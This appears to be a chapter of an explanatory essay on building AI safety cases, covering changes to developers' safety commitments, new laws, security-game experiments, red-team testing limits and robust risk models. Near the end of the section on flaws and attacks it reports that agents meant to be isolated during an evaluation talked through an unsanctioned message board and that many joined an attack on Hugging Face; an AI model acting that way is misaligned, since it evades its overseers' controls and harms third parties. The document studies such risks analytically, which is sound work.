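Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. It had met the requirements for its third safety level in 2025 at reasonable cost. But tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a capability threshold, governments had been slow to act, and the company might be unable to reach the higher levels alone. It could have defined those levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

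thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that if the promise had always depended on other companies, the policy could have said so, and that making an unconditional promise conditional was a massive change.

This change weakens commitments as evidence, whether or not it broke a promise. Anthropic made it openly, and its policy had always allowed revisions, but a safety case written in 2025 that relied on the pause commitment would still have lost that support within a year or so. Developers should therefore say who can change a policy, how much notice they will give, and whether a change invalidates the safety case. In version 3.0, Anthropic makes a more modest commitment of this kind, to keep the protections described in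 a risk report or to track and report noteworthy deviations.

A developer may also act without having promised to. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if its policy didn't require it. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company delayed its newest model in November to develop new protections, and might extend the delay in January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes it as a delay to training. Either way, a reviewer who set q to 1 after the February change would have been too pessimistic, although one voluntary delay is far too little evidence to estimate q precisely.

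### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, included a clause about competitors almost a year earlier. Under the April 2025 version, if OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, it may adjust the level of safeguards it requires of itself. It may do so only if it judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledges the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It must also share information to support the claim that its safeguards are more protective. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape".

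OpenAI's safeguards therefore depend partly on its competitors' choices. Suppose its filter misses 1% of harmful requests and a rival's misses 20%. OpenAI could weaken its filter until it missed 15% and still meet the requirement to stay ahead of the rival. Only the requirement about overall risk could rule that out, and OpenAI itself judges whether it meets that requirement. A safety case that relies on the 1% figure should list this clause as a defeater, or state that the case holds only if OpenAI hasn't used the clause.

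In August 2026, Constantin reports, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework again because it no longer fitted the systems being built. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links its new precautions to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's highest level of cyber capability. The company also paused one kind of training for about two weeks. OpenAI was slowing down while it revised its commitments, so a policy change isn't always a sign of less caution.

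### What the law makes binding

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some of these promises into legal duties. A developer of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or sooner if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects whistleblowers and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

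New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

These duties mainly concern honesty, reporting and following a published plan. SB 53 doesn't set a maximum level of risk or require a developer to fix a dangerous deployment within a month. If the developer puts a one-month deadline in its legal framework, it must comply, but it can later publish a different deadline and explain why, so the law makes it harder to miss the deadline quietly than to change it.

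A safety case that cites a legal duty should quote the developer's compliance document, since a stronger promise elsewhere may not carry the same duty. Anthropic writes that it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI similarly describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the document that addresses specific regulatory obligations, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

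The penalties may be too small to ensure compliance. A company with revenue of $500 million a year, the smallest that these duties cover, takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. It might lose more by withdrawing a popular product for a week than by paying the fine, though lawsuits and bad publicity could change that. These laws would give RobotCorp even less support, because they are aimed at companies that develop frontier models, not at customers who use those models to write software.

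### Choosing which evidence to show

A developer also decides what goes into the safety case. Suppose an unsafe system has a 20% chance of passing a red-team exercise. If the developer runs five independent exercises and reports only the best result, it has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of being able to report a pass. The reported result may be accurate, but the reader needs to know about the other four. OpenAI has argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Such a rule would limit a developer's freedom to choose when to document its safety work, and it could also require a list of every test.

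The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 why a reader may be justified in assuming the worst about missing evidence. Suppose developers hold drills to find out how long they need to restrict access, and the result is equally likely to be 5, 15, 25 or 35 days. They can keep the result secret but can't falsify it. If nobody published, readers would expect 20 days, so a developer with a result of 5 would publish. Readers would then expect an average of 25 days from the rest, so a developer with 15 would publish too. That would raise the expected average to 30 days, and a developer with 25 would publish as well. Only developers with 35 days have no reason to publish, so readers can infer that a developer who stays silent had that result.

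This is a worst-case reading, but it comes from a prediction of how developers behave. It depends on readers knowing that the developer has a result, and on publication being free and hard to fake. Suppose half of all developers have held no drill and can't prove it. In a typical group of eight, four have no result, and the other four have results of 5, 15, 25 and 35 days. Those with 5 or 15 days still publish. If readers expect an average of 20 days from the four without results, they will expect (4 × 20 + 25 + 35) / 6 = 23.3 days from a silent developer, so one with a result of 25 or 35 days does better by keeping quiet. Requiring every developer to hold the drill would remove this advantage of silence, even if publishing the result remained voluntary.

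A developer may also be right to withhold information for security reasons, such as details of a weakness in its filter that it hasn't yet fixed. Readers who assumed the worst about every redaction would push developers to publish information that helps attackers. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by giving outside reviewers a version of the risk report with few or no redactions. The reviewers then state publicly whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any hidden material bears on their disagreements with the company. But the policy requires this review only when a report covers highly capable models and its redactions would prevent an outside reader from judging its conclusions. Anthropic initially decides whether a report meets both conditions.

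## What do experiments and incidents show about adversaries' choices?

Unlike developers, attackers rarely share their records or agree to interviews, so researchers have paid volunteers to play attackers in simple games. They have also tested predictions about one group of real lawbreakers, poachers.

### Eight gates and three guards

The best-known games come from researchers at the University of Southern California. A player chooses one of eight gates to attack, knowing that guards stand behind three of them. The gates are modelled on the terminals of Los Angeles International Airport. For each gate, the screen shows the probability of a guard, the points the player wins if there is no guard, and the points lost if there is one. One gate had a guard with probability 0.59, a reward of 8 and a penalty of 3, so attacking it was worth about 1.5 points on average (0.41 × 8 − 0.59 × 3 ≈ 1.5).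 The researchers set the guards' probabilities by different methods and compare the defender's average scores.

In these games, unlike the two-door building, one side's gain isn't the other's loss. It therefore matters what the defender assumes about attackers:

- A defence against perfectly rational attackers assumes that they pick the gate worth most to themselves.
- A maximin defence assumes that they pick the gate that costs the defender most, even if it is a poor choice for them.
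- A quantal response defence assumes that they pick better gates more often, but might pick any of them.

If gate i is worth U(i) points to the attacker on average, the quantal response model gives

P(gate i) = e^(λU(i)) / Σ e^(λU(j))

where the sum runs over all the gates. When λ is 0 the attacker picks at random, and as λ grows the attacker picks the best gate more and more reliably. With λ = 0.76, an estimate from earlier players, someone choosing between gates worth 2 points and 1 point takes the better one 68% of the time.

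In the two-door building, relying on such a model could reduce the defender's average loss, but it could also increase it. The card plan, with the guard at door 1 one evening in four, loses $0.75 million on average whatever the intruder does. If intruders follow the formula with λ = 1 and gains counted in millions of dollars, the guard's best plan is to stand at door 1 on only 12% of evenings, for an expected loss of about $0.69 million. But if an intruder always takes the better door, that plan loses $0.88 million on average.

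In *Improved Computational Models of Human Behavior in Security Games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2011), 40 people each played 35 games, covering five defences for each of seven sets of rewards and penalties. A larger version of the study, *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013), tested ten defences, with at least 80 people playing each game. About two-thirds of the choices differed from those of a perfectly rational attacker. The quantal response defences had significantly better average scores than maximin in all seven settings, and beat the defence against perfectly rational attackers in six.

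In one setting, about 10% of players chose a gate that would gain them 1 point if it was unguarded and lose them 10 if it was guarded. Two of the other defences guarded this gate lightly because it seemed unattractive, and they lost points as a result. An analyst can make the same mistake by dropping an option because no sensible attacker would take it.

Maximin did better when the researchers looked at the defender's expected score against each individual player. It generally had the highest minimum and the narrowest range. A defence designed for the average attacker should do well when the score is an average, but a safety case that claims a limit on harm from any attacker in a class needs the scores against individual attackers.

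### A robust method and a better model

A method proposed by Pita, John and colleagues (2012) in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* soon overtook the quantal response defence. It starts from the attacker's best choice and limits how much the defender can lose if the attacker chooses something else, without predicting how often attackers make mistakes. In the version tested, if an attacker gives up half a point by picking a worse gate, the defender's expected score can fall by at most half a point. Setting the permitted loss to zero gives the same guarantee as maximin, and making it very large gives the defence against perfectly rational attackers, so the method lies between the two.

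Pita and colleagues recruited 363 people, who played 8,823 games in 104 settings. In the 100 new settings, the robust method did significantly better in 42 and the quantal response defence in 6, with no clear difference in the other 52. A statistical test rejected the quantal response model's forecast of how players would divide themselves among the gates in 83 of the 100 settings. They then re-estimated λ for 15 of the settings where the robust method had won. The estimates ranged from 0.01, which is almost random play, to 1.39. With the new values, the robust method still won 8 of the 15 and lost none.

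A year later, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, reversed the result with a better model of the players. They kept the formula but replaced the average value of a gate with a simple score:

score = −9.85 × (probability of a guard) + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

where the penalty is a negative number. They estimated the three weights from 33 people playing ten games. According to these weights, raising the probability of a guard by 10 percentage points puts players off as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 points. The new model's forecasts passed the statistical test in 51% of 100 settings, compared with 8% for the old model in the same comparison.

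Nguyen and colleagues used 547 participants and 11,102 games in all, including games with 24 gates and nine guards. For their main comparisons they picked 22 settings in which the defences differed substantially. The table counts the settings in which one defence did significantly better than the other:

| Players and game | Model-based defence better | No clear difference | Robust defence better |
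|---|---|---|---|
| Pita and colleagues: online players, old model | 6 | 52 | 42 |
| Nguyen and colleagues: online players, new model | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Same, but the robust defence also uses the new model | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, weights from online players | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| 24 gates, weights from the eight-gate game | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| 24 gates, weights estimated again | 11 | 10 | 1 |

A poor probabilistic model therefore did worse than a method that made no forecast, and a good one did better. The good model's lead shrank when the researchers applied the model to different people or a bigger game, and recovered once they had data from the bigger game. In the third row, the robust defence used the new model both to judge what attackers wanted and to decide how much loss to permit, and nearly caught up. Most of the benefit seems to have come from knowing what attackers cared about,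 and either kind of defence can use that knowledge.

### How much do the games say about real attackers?

Players in these experiments had little at stake. In the 2013 study by Yang and colleagues, they received 50 cents for taking part and a bonus of one cent a point, which averaged $1.45, for about 28 minutes' play. Pita and colleagues paid $1.50 plus 15 cents a point on a small sample of each player's games, and nobody could finish owing money. A real attacker who chooses badly may go to prison. That risk might make attackers think harder, bringing them closer to perfect rationality, or it might deter everyone except people with unusual aims. We can't tell from these games which effect is larger.

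The researchers recruited most players from the public through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The 27 intelligence experts were current or former members of an elite unit of the Israeli Intelligence Corps. They played somewhat more rationally, with an estimated λ of 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the online players. Even so, the model-based defence did better on average than the defence against perfectly rational attackers in all 22 settings, and significantly better in 19. This is good evidence that expertise alone doesn't make people choose perfectly. But the experts were also playing for points, and 27 people from one unit are a narrow sample.

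The rules of the game matter more for a safety case than the size of the payments. Every player had to attack, so the experiments don't measure how likely anyone is to try. Players knew the exact probability of a guard at each of the eight gates, and they couldn't test a gate first, share what they had learned or look for another gate. The games therefore help explain only how attackers choose between known options with known odds. *A Game of Thrones* (Kar, Fang and colleagues, 2015) moved on to repeated games, partly because earlier models learned from past attacks without allowing for how attackers adapt.

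### Rangers and poachers

Poachers have real motives, take real risks, and attack often enough to leave records. The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) is software that uses data from past patrols to predict where poachers are likely to set snares (wire traps for animals). *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes its first field test, which sent rangers to two rarely patrolled areas of Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. They found three sets of snares in a month, more than in 91% of past months. The test had no comparison group, so they might have found more snares that month for other reasons. In a second test, over eight months and 27 areas, rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre in areas with high predicted risk as in those with low predicted risk.

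Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, ran stricter tests in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They chose areas that rangers had seldom visited and didn't tell the rangers which ones the software had rated as risky. The table shows how many of the one-kilometre squares that rangers searched had signs of poaching:

| Predicted risk | Murchison Falls | Srepok |
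|---|---|---|
| High | 23 of 54 (43%) | 21 of 64 (33%) |
| Medium | 12 of 55 (22%) | 7 of 65 (11%) |
| Low | 3 of 23 (13%) | none |

The Cambodian result is more convincing. At Murchison Falls, rangers walked about twice as far in each high-risk square as in the others, perhaps because they could guess where poachers went, and more searching finds more snares. Per kilometre walked, they found poaching in slightly more medium-risk squares than high-risk ones. In the first trial at Srepok, in Cambodia, rangers put similar effort into all three risk groups, and the difference between the groups was still large.

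Rangers at Srepok also removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with the usual 200 or 300. Some of that increase may have other causes. Xu and colleagues warn against comparing results with historical averages because the number of rangers there had more than doubled in two years.

These trials tested only the predictions. Nobody sent one group of rangers on patrols based on the predictions and another on patrols designed for the worst case, then counted the surviving animals. Xu and colleagues report that allowing for uncertainty in the predictions increases the detection of snares by an average of 30%, but they calculated this figure rather than measuring it in the field. Their calculation scored both kinds of patrol by the same cautious formula used to design one of them.

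Patrols also change what poachers do. *Game Theory on the Ground*, by Xu, Perrault and colleagues, analysed records from the two Ugandan parks for 2010 to 2016. After rangers had patrolled a square more heavily, they were less likely to find poaching there in the next period, even allowing for how hard they searched the second time. In six of the eight comparisons, removing snares had a larger effect than walking. This makes sense because poachers rarely see rangers but notice when a snare has gone. Only 111 of the 89,491 patrol observations in Queen Elizabeth park were of poachers in person.

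Rangers were more likely to find poaching in a square if they had earlier found more of it in neighbouring squares. Xu and colleagues conclude that poachers respond to patrols by moving to nearby squares. This part of the evidence is weaker. Their model allows for some squares always being more attractive than others, but a temporary surge of poaching across a whole district would produce the same pattern even if patrols had not caused any poachers to move.

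In either case, old records lose value. Some parks have up to 20 years of data, but Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Against Poaching*, train their newer prediction model on at most the latest three years because staffing, prices and land use change. They also don't combine data from different parks.

An AI developer that catches thousands of fraudsters a year could build similar records and keep them current. No such records exist for a kind of attack that nobody has yet carried out, so the developer would have only the kind of expert forecasts that Brown and Cox doubted.

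### What a clean test result proves

Testing is the developer's other source of evidence, and random tests give the clearest guarantee. Suppose the safeguards stop all of 300 randomly drawn requests. If the true failure rate were 1%, the probability of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In general, n independent trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n. To support a failure rate of 1 in 20,000, RobotCorp would need about 60,000 trials without a failure. The same rule limits what the security games can show about rare behaviour. If none of the 547 players did something, as many as 1 in 180 similar people still might.

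The bound holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. Suppose a filter stops every harmful typed request but misses one harmful document in ten, and the tester draws 300 harmful requests from logs in which 5% are documents. The average failure rate is 0.5%, and the test has a 22% chance of finding no failures (0.995³⁰⁰). If it finds none, the tester would correctly report that the failure rate for requests like those in the logs is below 1%. An attacker who always uploads a document would still succeed 10% of the time.

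Testing 300 documents separately would almost certainly reveal this weakness. If 300 typed requests and 300 documents all failed to get through, the 1% bound would apply to each route, regardless of how many attackers chose each one. (The confidence that both bounds hold could be as low as 90%, because either test could give a misleading result.) But attackers also choose what to write in the document. In the earlier example, ten of a million phrasings got past the safeguards. An attacker needs only one of them, and a random sample of 300 would miss all ten 99.7% of the time.

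A red team searches for phrasings that make attacks succeed. Its best attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case success rate, so if that attack works half the time, the worst case is at least about 50%. If the red team finds nothing, the lower bound is zero, and the worst case could still be any rate. Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed far more often than fixed sets of test attacks suggest, so a high score on such a set is also weak evidence that the defence will stop them.

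A failed red-team exercise supports an upper limit only if the developer can argue that real attackers would do no better. Google DeepMind strengthens this argument by giving its red teams advantages that real attackers are unlikely to have. If a team with extra time and access fails, attackers without them will probably fail too. If the team succeeds, the developer has to work out whether the attack depended on those advantages. Telling the red team how the safeguards work doesn't count as an advantage, because by Kerckhoffs's standard the developer should assume that real attackers know this too. Even with every advantage, a small team may overlook something that one of 10,000 users tries.

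### Testing a model that anyone can modify

The gap between a lower bound and the true worst case matters especially for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer can't ban users or repair a safeguard after release, and attackers can retrain the model to remove its refusals. OpenAI tried such retraining itself before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, training the larger model to be as capable as it could make it in biology and in cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

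The retrained model did worse than o3, which OpenAI offers only through its own services and had rated below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, the retrained model might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but not enough to advance the frontier substantially. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

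This is a much better test than asking the original model harmful questions and counting its refusals, because real attackers will also be able to retrain the model. OpenAI also had more expertise and computing power than most attackers. But despite the paper's title, the result is only the best that one team achieved with the methods of mid-2025. Someone may find a better way to retrain the same weights, which OpenAI can't recall.

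The comparison with other models is also out of date. Models released since then have changed what attackers can do without gpt-oss, which affects its uplift but not the harm someone could do with it. A developer releasing a stronger open-weight model now would have to repeat the exercise, since neither comparison would apply to that model.

### Flaws and attacks in 2026

Computer security data give a rough idea of how many of the available options attackers take. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports figures from the security firm VulnCheck. By mid-November, more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

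An analyst who assumed that attackers would exploit every known flaw would have been wrong about roughly 70 flaws for each one that attackers used. But the number of known flaws doubled while the share exploited stayed steady, so the number exploited also doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. If attackers could have handled only a fixed number of flaws, the share would have halved. They seem to have kept up with the supply, perhaps with help from AI, though the figures aren't enough to tell why. The count of exploited flaws may also rise, because attackers have had little time to use the most recently recorded flaws, and some attacks go unnoticed.

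The 1.4% exploitation rate, like a burglary rate, is more useful to an insurer than to the owner of one important system. If a company's software contains 50 recorded flaws, and each has an independent 1.4% chance of being exploited somewhere, the chance that at least one is exploited somewhere is about 51%. Attackers also don't choose flaws at random, and a serious flaw in widely used software is much more attractive to them than the average one.

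The two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, were of that kind. Researchers had found them with the help of AI models, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21, according to *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026). News of the flaws had leaked early. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (TechTarget, 2026). By October 26, attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had left vulnerable as decoys, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026).

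Attackers may have had less opportunity because so many sites installed the fixes or restricted access, and five days is a short time in which to judge, so we can't conclude that the sites overreacted. The decoys show that the attack worked and that somebody was willing to try it, but it remained uncertain how many attackers would act before the sites were repaired.

The sites could decide whether to limit access using only a rough estimate of the probability of a successful attack. Suppose limiting access for a day costs a site $50,000 and a successful attack would cost it $5 million. If the restriction prevents the attack, it is worthwhile when the probability of a successful attack that day is above 1%. Many managers would have put the probability higher than that while a working attack was circulating and no fix was installed. The same calculation would not justify limiting access for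 months, because the cost would keep rising while the probability fell as repairs were made.

METR's (2026) *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that in July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during an evaluation communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of some 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face. A risk model that assumed the agents were isolated would have left out communication between them, so neither its average nor its worst case would have covered what they did.

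## Can one claim combine probabilities with a worst case?

Evidence about attackers seldom supports a single probability, but it often rules some probabilities out. Suppose the company with the two-route filter doesn't know what share of attackers will upload documents (route B) instead of typing their requests (route A), but has good reason to think that no more than 30% will. It can use 30% as an upper limit without choosing an exact figure.

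The filter misses 0.02 of harmful typed requests and 0.10 of harmful documents. If a share b of attempts uses documents, an attempt succeeds with probability

0.02(1 − b) + 0.10b = 0.02 + 0.08b

The 5% share in the logs gives the average of 0.024, and a share of 100% gives the worst case of 0.10. If the share b can be anything from 0 to 0.3, the probability is at most 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.3 = 0.044. Using this range replaces a single estimate with a set of probabilities, meaning all the distributions that fit what is known.

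Gilboa and Schmeidler gave this approach its best-known form in 1989, in *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior*. Their rule works out each act's expected payoff under every distribution in the set, keeps the lowest, and picks the act whose lowest expected payoff is highest:

max over acts f of min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

Here C is the set of distributions and u(f) is the payoff from act f.

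In the earlier release example, releasing the AI system to everyone pays 10 without a serious attack and −20 with one, a restricted release pays 6 or −8, and holding back pays 0. Suppose the company thinks that the probability of a serious attack is between 0.05 and 0.3. Both kinds of release do worst at 0.3:

- release to everyone: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- release with restrictions: 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 8 = 1.8
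- hold back: 0

Under this rule, the company chooses the restricted release. If the set contained only the company's earlier estimate of 0.1, the rule would amount to maximising the expected payoff, and the company would release to everyone. If the set contained every probability from 0 to 1, the rule would be plain maximin, and the company would hold back.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if they follow this rule with some set of distributions. One condition, uncertainty aversion, is that if two acts seem equally good, tossing a coin to decide between them is at least as good as either. Suppose a break-in through either door of the two-door building would cost $1 million, and the guard knows nothing about the intruder's habits. Standing at either door has a worst expected loss of $1 million, but letting a fair coin decide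 cuts it to $500,000. Someone with a single probability for the intruder's choice would see no benefit in tossing a coin between two equally good doors.

### Robust optimisation

Brown and Cox recommended robust optimisation to terrorism analysts, and it uses the same kind of rule. Their example has three cases, which differ in what the attacker can find out beforehand. Across the three, protecting against attack B leads to at most 342,000 expected deaths, while splitting the money between attacks A and B leads to at most 144,000, so the defender should split it.

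Splitting is the cautious choice, but it results in 60,000 more deaths on average if the attacker can't learn anything useful. In return, the defender doesn't have to say how likely the attacker is to learn something useful.

The calculation is often easy because an expected loss is a weighted average, so it is highest at an extreme point of the set. For the filter, the analyst needs to check only the shares 0 and 0.3. For Brown and Cox's defender, checking the three cases also covers any uncertain mixture of them.

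### Ranges at every step

An interval Markov decision process extends this to a series of events. It replaces the single probability of each move between states with a range. To find the highest probability of harm, a program works backwards as before, but also picks the least favourable probabilities that the ranges allow:

V(s) = max over actions a of max over allowed P of Σ P(s′) × V(s′)

Suppose tests show only that the filter misses between 0.01 and 0.03 of harmful typed requests and between 0.08 and 0.15 of harmful documents. An attacker who can choose the route succeeds with probability at most 0.15 on one try and at most 1 − 0.85² ≈ 0.28 on two. If no more than 30% of tries use documents, the limit for one try is 0.7 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.066. The 0.066 limit allows for uncertainty about both the filter and the attackers.

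Interval models can be more cautious than the analyst intends, because they can use a different worst-case probability at each step. Suppose a guard is on duty each evening with the same unknown probability p, between 0.2 and 0.8. A thief has to plant a card reader while the guard is away, then copy the guard's pass the next evening, when the guard must be present. For any fixed p, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)p, which is at most 0.25. An interval model uses 0.2 for the first evening and 0.8 for the second, which gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. This is a valid upper limit, but a company that relied on it might pay for protection it doesn't need.

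### Failures that may be linked

Analysts may know how often each safeguard fails without knowing whether the failures tend to happen together. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that allows for every way the failures could be related. It calculates an upper limit on the probability that an AI agent's next action would break a security policy, and blocks the action if the limit is too high.

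In their example, an agent removes confidential details from file a, merges the result with file b, and tries to send the merged file to an outside company. File a is sensitive with probability 0.9, file b is sensitive with probability 0.2, and the removal tool fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the probability of a leak is:

- through file a: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- through either file: 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272

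Without the independence assumption, the tool's failures might all happen when file a is sensitive, so the probability of a leak through file a could be as high as 0.1. Those leaks might also happen only when file b is harmless, so the total probability of a leak could be as high as 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A company that blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more would therefore block this one, but would allow it if the company assumed independence.

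The difference can be much larger. When an agent runs the same removal tool on a file twice, both runs would fail with probability 0.1² = 0.01 if their failures were independent. But a tool that overlooks a name the first time will probably overlook it again, so the true probability may be close to 0.1.

An exact calculation has to consider every combination of events, which takes too long for a complicated task. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster approximation that never underestimates the risk. On one set of recorded agent runs, with a risk limit of 20%, it blocked exactly the actions that the exact calculation would have blocked. A method that assumed independence blocked only 60% of those actions, but it also drew each uncertain probability at random from its range. When the researchers gave it the top of every range instead, it blocked 96%, so most of the gap in this test came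 from the ranges and not from the assumption of independence. The researchers also generated the probabilities at random and treated the exact calculation as the right answer, so the test shows that the approximation is accurate, but not how many real leaks it would prevent.

The method assumes that attackers can't affect how often the tools fail. If an attacker can choose wording that the removal tool always misses, the tool's failure probability is 1 instead of 0.1, and the limit on the probability of a leak rises from 0.3 to 1. An analyst who expects such attackers would have to use the tool's failure rate on the worst wording, which the method doesn't calculate.

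The limit also becomes less useful on long tasks. If an agent handles 50 files and each has a 2% chance of causing a leak, the limit on the chance of at least one leak is 50 × 2% = 100%, compared with an actual chance of about 64% if the leaks are independent. Evidence about how the failures are related can lower the limit.

### Taking the attack as given

Analysts who protect nuclear sites often avoid estimating the probability of an attack by setting it to 1. The result is called conditional risk:

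conditional risk = P(attack succeeds, given that it happens) × consequences

The guards have to reach the intruders in time and then defeat them. If they arrive in time with probability 0.9, and then defeat the intruders with probability 0.8, they stop the attack with probability 0.72, so the attackers succeed with probability 0.28. This calculation assumes the worst case, that the attackers decide to attack, and uses probabilities only for how the guards perform. Exercises can provide evidence for those probabilities. The 1 in 500 figure for a determined attacker on RobotCorp was likewise conditional on an attack.

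A conditional figure can't be added to the risk of accidents, because that risk already includes how often accidents happen. It also gives no reason to spend more on a site that attracts many attackers than on one that attracts none. It covers a single attack, so a claim about a whole year still needs the number of attacks in that year.

Some people have wanted to put a low attack frequency back into the equation for US Department of Energy sites, partly to save money. One objection is that attacks may be rare because the sites are well protected. If so, the low frequency can't justify cutting the protection, because attacks would probably become more frequent as a result.

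### Turning doubt into risk

In the early 1990s, the main software for shutting down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was supposed to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence gave enough confidence in this figure. After a review of the plant's other protection, regulators accepted 1 in 1,000 instead. According to *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), part of the reasoning seems to have been that people who were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000 could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as true.

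They worked out when this is justified. Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is at most y, and will say nothing more. The most pessimistic belief that fits this statement is that the failure probability is exactly y with probability 1 − x, and that the system is certain to fail with probability x. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most

(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

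If the expert is 99% confident of a failure probability of 0.001 or less, x is 0.01 and y is 0.001, which gives 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001 = 0.01099. This is about eleven times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. To support a safe figure of 1 in 1,000 with a claim of 1 in 10,000, as at Sizewell, an expert would need 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim. To meet RobotCorp's limit of 1 in 20,000 on malicious harm, an expert would need 99.995% confidence even in a claim that such harm is impossible.

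In their paper on confidence, Barrett and colleagues express the overall belief that an AI system is safe as a function of the probability stated in a claim and the confidence in that claim, but they don't specify the function. Bishop and colleagues' formula is a cautious choice for it.

They consider the formula too conservative to be useful on its own, but a few successful tests improve it greatly. For an expert who begins with 99% confidence in a failure probability of 0.0005 or less, the limit falls as follows:

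| Demands without a failure | Limit on the probability of failure next time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010495 |
| 1 | 0.003011 |
| 10 | 0.000852 |
| 50 | 0.000573 |
| 1,000 | 0.000504 |

One success rules out the possibility that the software always fails, which accounted for most of the original limit. The limit never falls below 0.0005, because the expert gave no opinion about smaller values. But if the expert also thinks there is a 50% chance that the software has no faults, 1,000 successes lower the limit to 0.000189.

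These improvements require test demands drawn in the same way as real ones, so they don't apply to an attacker who chooses what to send. The original formula still applies if the expert's statement is about the worst route. An expert who is 99% confident that no route past a filter works more than 1 time in 1,000 can put any attacker's chance of success on a single attempt at no more than 0.01099. The expert's 1% doubt can include the possibility that somebody overlooked a route, which an ordinary worst case leaves out.

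With repeated attempts, the analyst should count the doubt about the filter only once, because if the expert is wrong, every attempt faces the same bad filter. Treating 0.01099 as an independent probability for each of ten attempts gives a 10.5% chance of at least one success. On the most pessimistic belief, the correct figure is 1 − 0.99 × 0.999¹⁰, or about 2.0%, if the attempts on a good filter are independent.

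### A complete claim

The company with the two-route filter might estimate that attackers will make five attempts a year, counting each request as one attempt, while having little idea which route they will use. It could then estimate the number of attempts and assume the worst about the route:

| Attempts per year | Routes as in the logs | At most 30% by route B | Always route B |
|---|---|---|---|
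| 5 (estimate) | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| 10 (upper limit) | 0.24 | 0.44 | 1.0 |

The figures are expected successes per year. Written out in full, the claim might be:

> The expected number of harmful requests that get past the filter next year is at most 0.5. This figure assumes an average of five attempts, which the company estimated from account records and expert judgement. It also assumes that every attempt uses the worse of the two known routes, an uploaded document, which gets through 10% of the time. With ten attempts, the company's upper limit, the figure is 1.0. The claim covers attackers who can reach the system only through typed requests and documents. It no longer applies if the company changes the filter.

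A reader can see from this which decision the company estimated and which it treated as a worst case. Anyone who thinks five is too low can also use a different number. If the company could accept at most 0.8 successes a year, the claim would hold for up to eight attempts.

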